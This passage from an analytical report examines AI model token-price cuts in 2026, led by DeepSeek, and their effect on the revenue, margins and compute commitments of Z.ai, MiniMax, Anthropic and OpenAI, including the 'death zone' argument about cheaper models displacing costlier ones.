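| ARR in August | about $1.6 billion | over $800 million |

Z.ai and MiniMax became much more exposed to token prices within a year. In 2025, Z.ai earned 73.7% of its revenue by installing models on customers' own computers, mainly for government bodies and large companies. MiniMax earned about two thirds of its revenue from consumer apps such as Talkie, where users chat with fictional characters. By mid-2026, most of both companies' revenue came from businesses and developers, who can compare prices and switch.

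Z.ai and MiniMax had also grown a great deal since the half-year accounts. Z.ai's ARR implies revenue of about $133 million in August, nearly as much as in the entire first half. MiniMax's implies about $67 million, more than half of its first-half total. The margins in the accounts therefore date from when both companies were much smaller than they were at the time of DeepSeek's price cut.

Growth alone would not have made MiniMax profitable. Its gross profit for the first half was about $21 million, and its adjusted loss implies that other costs were about $52 million a month. At August's level of sales, a 17.9% gross margin would yield a gross profit of $12 million a month. To break even on those sales without cutting other costs, MiniMax would have needed a gross margin of about 78%, close to what DeepSeek reportedly earned on its API. A company in that position has to lower its cost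 per token before it can afford to compete on price.

Z.ai had more room to cut prices, at least until August. It told analysts that from the start of the year to 31 August, token use on its platform grew more than fortyfold and its average API price doubled. This implies that API revenue grew about eightyfold. GLM-5.3-Flash came out only five days before the period ended, so its low price had little time to affect the average.

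The Flash model could reduce Z.ai's revenue even if Z.ai kept every customer. If customers moved half of their GLM-5.3 use to Flash, at a tenth of the price, Z.ai would earn 45% less from the same number of tokens. 钛媒体 argued that Z.ai had to keep volume growing faster than prices fell and cut inference costs faster than it cut prices.

The two customers that Jefferies estimates provide at least 31% of Z.ai's ARR are also large enough to bargain. If both got a 20% discount and usage and costs stayed the same, Z.ai's revenue would fall by about 6%, and all of the lost revenue would come out of gross profit.

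### Anthropic

The most detailed evidence comes from Anthropic, which had to publish its accounts when it applied in October to list its shares on Nasdaq. It added third-quarter results on 2 November (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*). The table combines these results with figures from Sacra's *Anthropic*. The compute costs for the first two quarters are calculated from Sacra's ratio of revenue to compute and the nine-month total.

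| 2026 | January–March | April–June | July–September |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $4.7 billion | $11.6 billion | $17.0 billion |
| Compute and infrastructure | $3.4 billion | $5.6 billion | $9.9 billion |
| Compute as a share of revenue | 72% | 48% | 58% |
| Operating result | −$1.67 billion | +$0.97 billion | −$0.57 billion |

Anthropic's gross margin on customers' requests must be higher than the 42% left after subtracting the compute share from 100%, because its compute costs include training and research as well as inference. The totals do not show how much higher.

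Anthropic blamed the third-quarter loss mainly on a $2 billion non-cash charge for matching donations and $5 billion of compute rented at short notice, which cost "significantly more" than compute under its long-term contracts. The short-notice compute made up just over half of the quarter's compute bill, and Anthropic would have avoided the operating loss if it had paid 12% less for it.

Anthropic estimated that lower prices on new model versions and contractual discounts reduced its revenue by about $600 million between the second and third quarters (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*). Without these price cuts and discounts, the same usage would have raised revenue by 52% instead of 47%. Growth in use therefore added about ten times as much revenue as the lower prices removed.

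The price cuts affected profit more than revenue. Anthropic's operating margin, excluding share-based pay and charitable charges, fell from 19% to 15%. Adding back $600 million of revenue, with usage and costs unchanged, would raise the margin to about 18%. Price cuts could therefore account for most of the fall, although Anthropic attributed it mainly to expensive short-term compute. This calculation somewhat overstates the harm from the cuts, because some customers would have bought less at the old prices and some of the newer models may be cheaper to run.

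Hardly any of the $600 million can be a response to V4.1 Flash, because only 21 of the quarter's 92 days came after DeepSeek's cut, and Anthropic sold Opus 5.5 at its lower price for only the last nine. The estimate probably leaves out a 50% price increase that Anthropic cancelled, since the increase never appeared in its revenue. Anthropic had planned to raise Sonnet 5 to $3 for input and $15 for output in September, according to The Stack's *Anthropic follows OpenAI with frontier model price cuts*. It dropped the plan in August without explaining why.

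Anthropic is less dependent on individual customers than Z.ai. Its five largest customers brought in about 25% of revenue in the first nine months, and none exceeded 10%. But 79% of its revenue came from usage-based charges, which fall when token prices do, and only 21% came from subscriptions.

Anthropic's costs are much harder to lower. It has committed to about $895 billion of future spending, nearly all on compute and infrastructure. Of that, $69.8 billion is due in the twelve months after September, equal to 87% of Sacra's estimate of its annualised revenue in October. If prices fall faster than use grows, Anthropic still has to make most of these payments. *Anthropic更新招股书* (吕, 2026) reports that about $214 billion of the total is in contracts that Anthropic could end or that depend on conditions such as a partner's financing.

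Cloud companies are the sellers in these contracts. Google's cloud business alone is due about $121 billion from Anthropic, regardless of what Anthropic charges per token. Long-term contracts can make further price cuts more likely, because a developer that has already paid for capacity gains from filling it even at a low price.

### OpenAI

OpenAI has filed confidentially to go public, so its figures come from investor documents and executives' statements. In the first quarter of 2026 it had revenue of $5.7 billion and direct costs of $3.5 billion, mostly for inference. This gave it a gross margin of 39%, up from 33% a year earlier. Research and development cost another $8.6 billion, 龙 reported, so even free inference would not have made the company profitable.

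OpenAI's revenue grew 18% in the second quarter, to about $6.7 billion, and nearly 50% in the third, to $10 billion. Luna's lower price applied from 30 July and Sol's from 21 August, so OpenAI was charging less for much of the quarter in which growth accelerated. Its finance chief, Sarah Friar, said that revenue from businesses had doubled in three months to half of the total, according to 东方财富网's *OpenAI三季度营收环比增近50%至100亿美元 企业业务单季翻倍* (2026). On those figures, businesses provided about $2.5 billion of the $3.3 billion increase.

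OpenAI's adjusted operating loss also grew, from $10.1 billion to $10.9 billion. As a share of revenue, it fell from 150% to 109%, 金融界's *OpenAI季度营收暴增近50%至百亿美元，但亏损仍在扩大* (2026) reported, citing the Wall Street Journal. But excluding share-based pay, the first-quarter loss was about $7 billion, or 123% of revenue, so OpenAI was only a little closer to breaking even in September than in March.

These losses include research and training, so they cannot show whether the price cuts reduced OpenAI's gross margin. But gross profit probably grew. If the margin was still 39% in the second quarter, OpenAI earned a gross profit of $2.6 billion. It would have earned the same in the third quarter with a margin of only 26%. Gross profit would have fallen only if the price cuts and any change in the kind of work customers bought had reduced the margin by more than a third.

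The growth had causes besides lower prices. The Information's *OpenAI Revenue Jumps to $10 Billion in Third Quarter* attributed it to demand for newer models and business products. The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026) listed "aggressive price cuts" alongside better models and agents. OpenAI changed its prices, models and products within a few weeks, so revenue figures alone don't show how much each contributed.

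### Whether volume made up for price

Ramp's average price fell from $1.15 per million tokens in March to 68 cents in September. Customers would have had to use 69% more tokens to offset that drop. A wider market average cited by 格隆汇 fell further, from over $1.40 in early March to between 50 and 80 cents.

Customers spent more in total. OpenAI and Anthropic together took in $10.4 billion in the first quarter, $18.3 billion in the second and $27 billion in the third. Anthropic's net revenue retention was about 900%, meaning that a given group of customers was paying about nine times what it had paid a year earlier.

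Lower prices did not necessarily cause the growth, because use was already growing very fast at the old prices and some of the later growth would have happened anyway. The two companies' combined revenue grew by 75% in the second quarter, before OpenAI's big cuts, and by 48% in the third. The dollar increase was slightly larger in the third quarter, at $8.7 billion compared with $7.8 billion in the second.

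Anthropic's accounts also suggest that list prices explain only part of the decline Ramp measured. The $600 million in price reductions was 3.4% of what Anthropic's third-quarter revenue would otherwise have been, while Ramp's average fell 41% over six months. The two figures cover different periods and customers, but the gap is so large that many customers probably moved to cheaper models or reread more cached text.

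Rankings by token volume have the opposite weakness, because they count cheap and expensive tokens alike. In the week to 18 August, Luna was third on OpenRouter and Claude Opus 5 was ninth, according to Sacra. At list prices at the time, each kind of token cost 21 to 25 times as much on Opus 5 as on Luna. With a similar mix of tokens, Luna would have needed over twenty times Opus 5's volume to bring in as much money. OpenRouter warns that token volume does not translate directly into requests, users or spending.

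### Price per token and cost per task

What a customer pays for a finished piece of work depends on more than the token price:

cost per finished task = price per token × tokens per attempt × attempts needed

Harrison Rolfes, an analyst at the financial data company PitchBook, argued in July that models with the most expensive tokens can complete work at the lowest cost (Rolfes 2026, *Anthropic Is Winning on Value, Not Price*). But in Artificial Analysis' tests from the same summer, Claude Fable 5 cost roughly a hundred times as much per task as V4-Flash, so V4-Flash would still have been far cheaper if it had needed a few extra attempts.

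Rolfes' argument is stronger when a failure costs the customer time. The 100-step agent job costs 10 cents on V4.1 Flash off-peak and $4.21 on Claude Opus 5.5. Suppose, purely for illustration, that V4.1 Flash completes 60% of such jobs and Opus 90%, and that an employee needs $15 worth of time to repair each failure. The average costs are then:

V4.1 Flash: $0.10 + (0.40 × $15) = $6.10

Claude Opus 5.5: $4.21 + (0.10 × $15) = $5.71

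At these success rates, Opus is cheaper whenever a failure costs more than $13.70. V4.1 Flash would be much cheaper for work that software can check and repeat automatically. A company can therefore sensibly use both, reserving the more expensive Opus for work in which mistakes matter most.

A fall in the cost per task can also reduce a seller's revenue by more than the cut in its list prices. Anthropic cut the input and output rates for Opus by 20%, which it could offset by selling 25% more tokens. But if customers pay 40% less for a typical workload, as Anthropic estimated, they would have to run 67% more work for its revenue to recover.

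### The DeepSeek "death zone"

Artificial Analysis' term for the models that DeepSeek threatens, the "death zone", has been described in two ways. In August, Rai described it as a zone in which "costlier or less capable models" would become unnecessary. Read literally, that includes every model more expensive than DeepSeek's, even the best. Bloomberg described it more narrowly in September, as including only models that cost more without being clearly better.

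The narrower version is hard to dispute if customers care only about price and ability, can measure both, and can switch easily. Some evidence supports those assumptions. Use of V4-Flash on OpenCode halved after DeepSeek raised its prices in August, although a free rival model was also available. In June, Matt Rogers, who runs the household technology company Mill, called the risk of businesses moving to cheaper models "existential" in Axios' *Anthropic faces AI spending backlash before IPO* (2026). Large bills also give customers a reason to look at alternatives. A consultant had told Axios that a client accidentally spent half a billion dollars on Claude in one month.

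The usual reply is that companies also pay for security, reliability and control over where their data goes. In September, some DeepSeek customers wanted to keep V4-Pro even though it was clearly in the death zone for programming and agent work, which gives this reply some support.

Data location protects US companies less than one might expect, because hosts outside China sell Chinese models too. Fireworks, an American host, runs Moonshot's Kimi K3 on US servers and keeps no customer data, according to Sacra. Cursor, which makes programming software, built its Composer 2.5 model on Moonshot's Kimi K2.5. According to Mowshowitz (2026) in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Anthropic's own data retention terms for Fable contributed to its slower third quarter, along with unpopular versions of Opus and a strong new model from OpenAI.

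Customers sometimes switch model providers for reasons other than price or ability. Forbes reported in November that Spellbook, which sells contract-review software, had moved much of its model spending from Anthropic to OpenAI after Anthropic launched a competing legal product.

Most of the available figures are too old to test the death zone argument against V4.1 Flash:

| Figure | Period | Time covered after 10 September |
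|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's gross margin | January–March | none |
| Z.ai's and MiniMax's revenue and losses | January–June | none |
| DeepSeek's API margin | January–July | none |
| OpenRouter ranking | week to 18 August | none |
| Z.ai's and MiniMax's ARR | August | none |
| Ramp's average price | September, to the 22nd at the latest | less than two weeks |
| Anthropic's and OpenAI's quarterly results | July–September | three weeks |
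| OpenAI's ARR | end of September | three weeks |
| Anthropic's ARR | end of October | seven weeks |

The later figures do not show customers abandoning the expensive models. OpenAI's ARR was about $50 billion at the end of September, according to 金融界's *OpenAI季度营收首次达到100亿美元* (2026). Its revenue for the whole quarter annualizes to only $40 billion, so sales were well above the quarter's average by its end. Sacra estimates that Anthropic's ARR rose from $65 billion in July to $80 billion at the end of October. The July figure is about $5.4 billion a month, as Morningstar's *How Anthropic makes money* calculated. Anthropic averaged $5.7 billion a month over the third quarter, and the October estimate implies about $6.7 billion a month, after both DeepSeek and Anthropic had cut prices.

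The split of the two companies' combined revenue was also stable in the third quarter. OpenAI's share stayed at 37%, after falling from 55% in the first quarter to that level in the second. Anthropic's share is somewhat inflated because it counts sales made through cloud partners as its own revenue, while OpenAI counts only its part of some such sales. This accounting difference affects the level of the shares more than the trend.

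Sacra estimated DeepSeek's September revenue at $1 billion a year, about an eightieth of Anthropic's in October. But DeepSeek could take a noticeable amount of work from Anthropic while its own revenue remained small. When a customer moves the 100-step job from Opus 5.5 to V4.1 Flash, Anthropic loses about $42 for every dollar DeepSeek gains. If all of DeepSeek's revenue had come from such moves, Anthropic would have lost about $42 billion a year, more than half its ARR. The true figure must be far lower, because many of DeepSeek's customers would never have paid Opus prices and others came from cheap rivals.

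MiniMax would be a better test of the narrower argument than OpenAI or Anthropic. Its M3 model was more expensive than V4.1 Flash off-peak, the company had little margin to give up, and about 80% of its ARR came from business customers. Its accounts for the second half of 2026 will be the first to cover the months after DeepSeek's cut. OpenAI and Anthropic are poor tests because their best models are clearly more capable than DeepSeek's and they don't publish revenue for their small ones.
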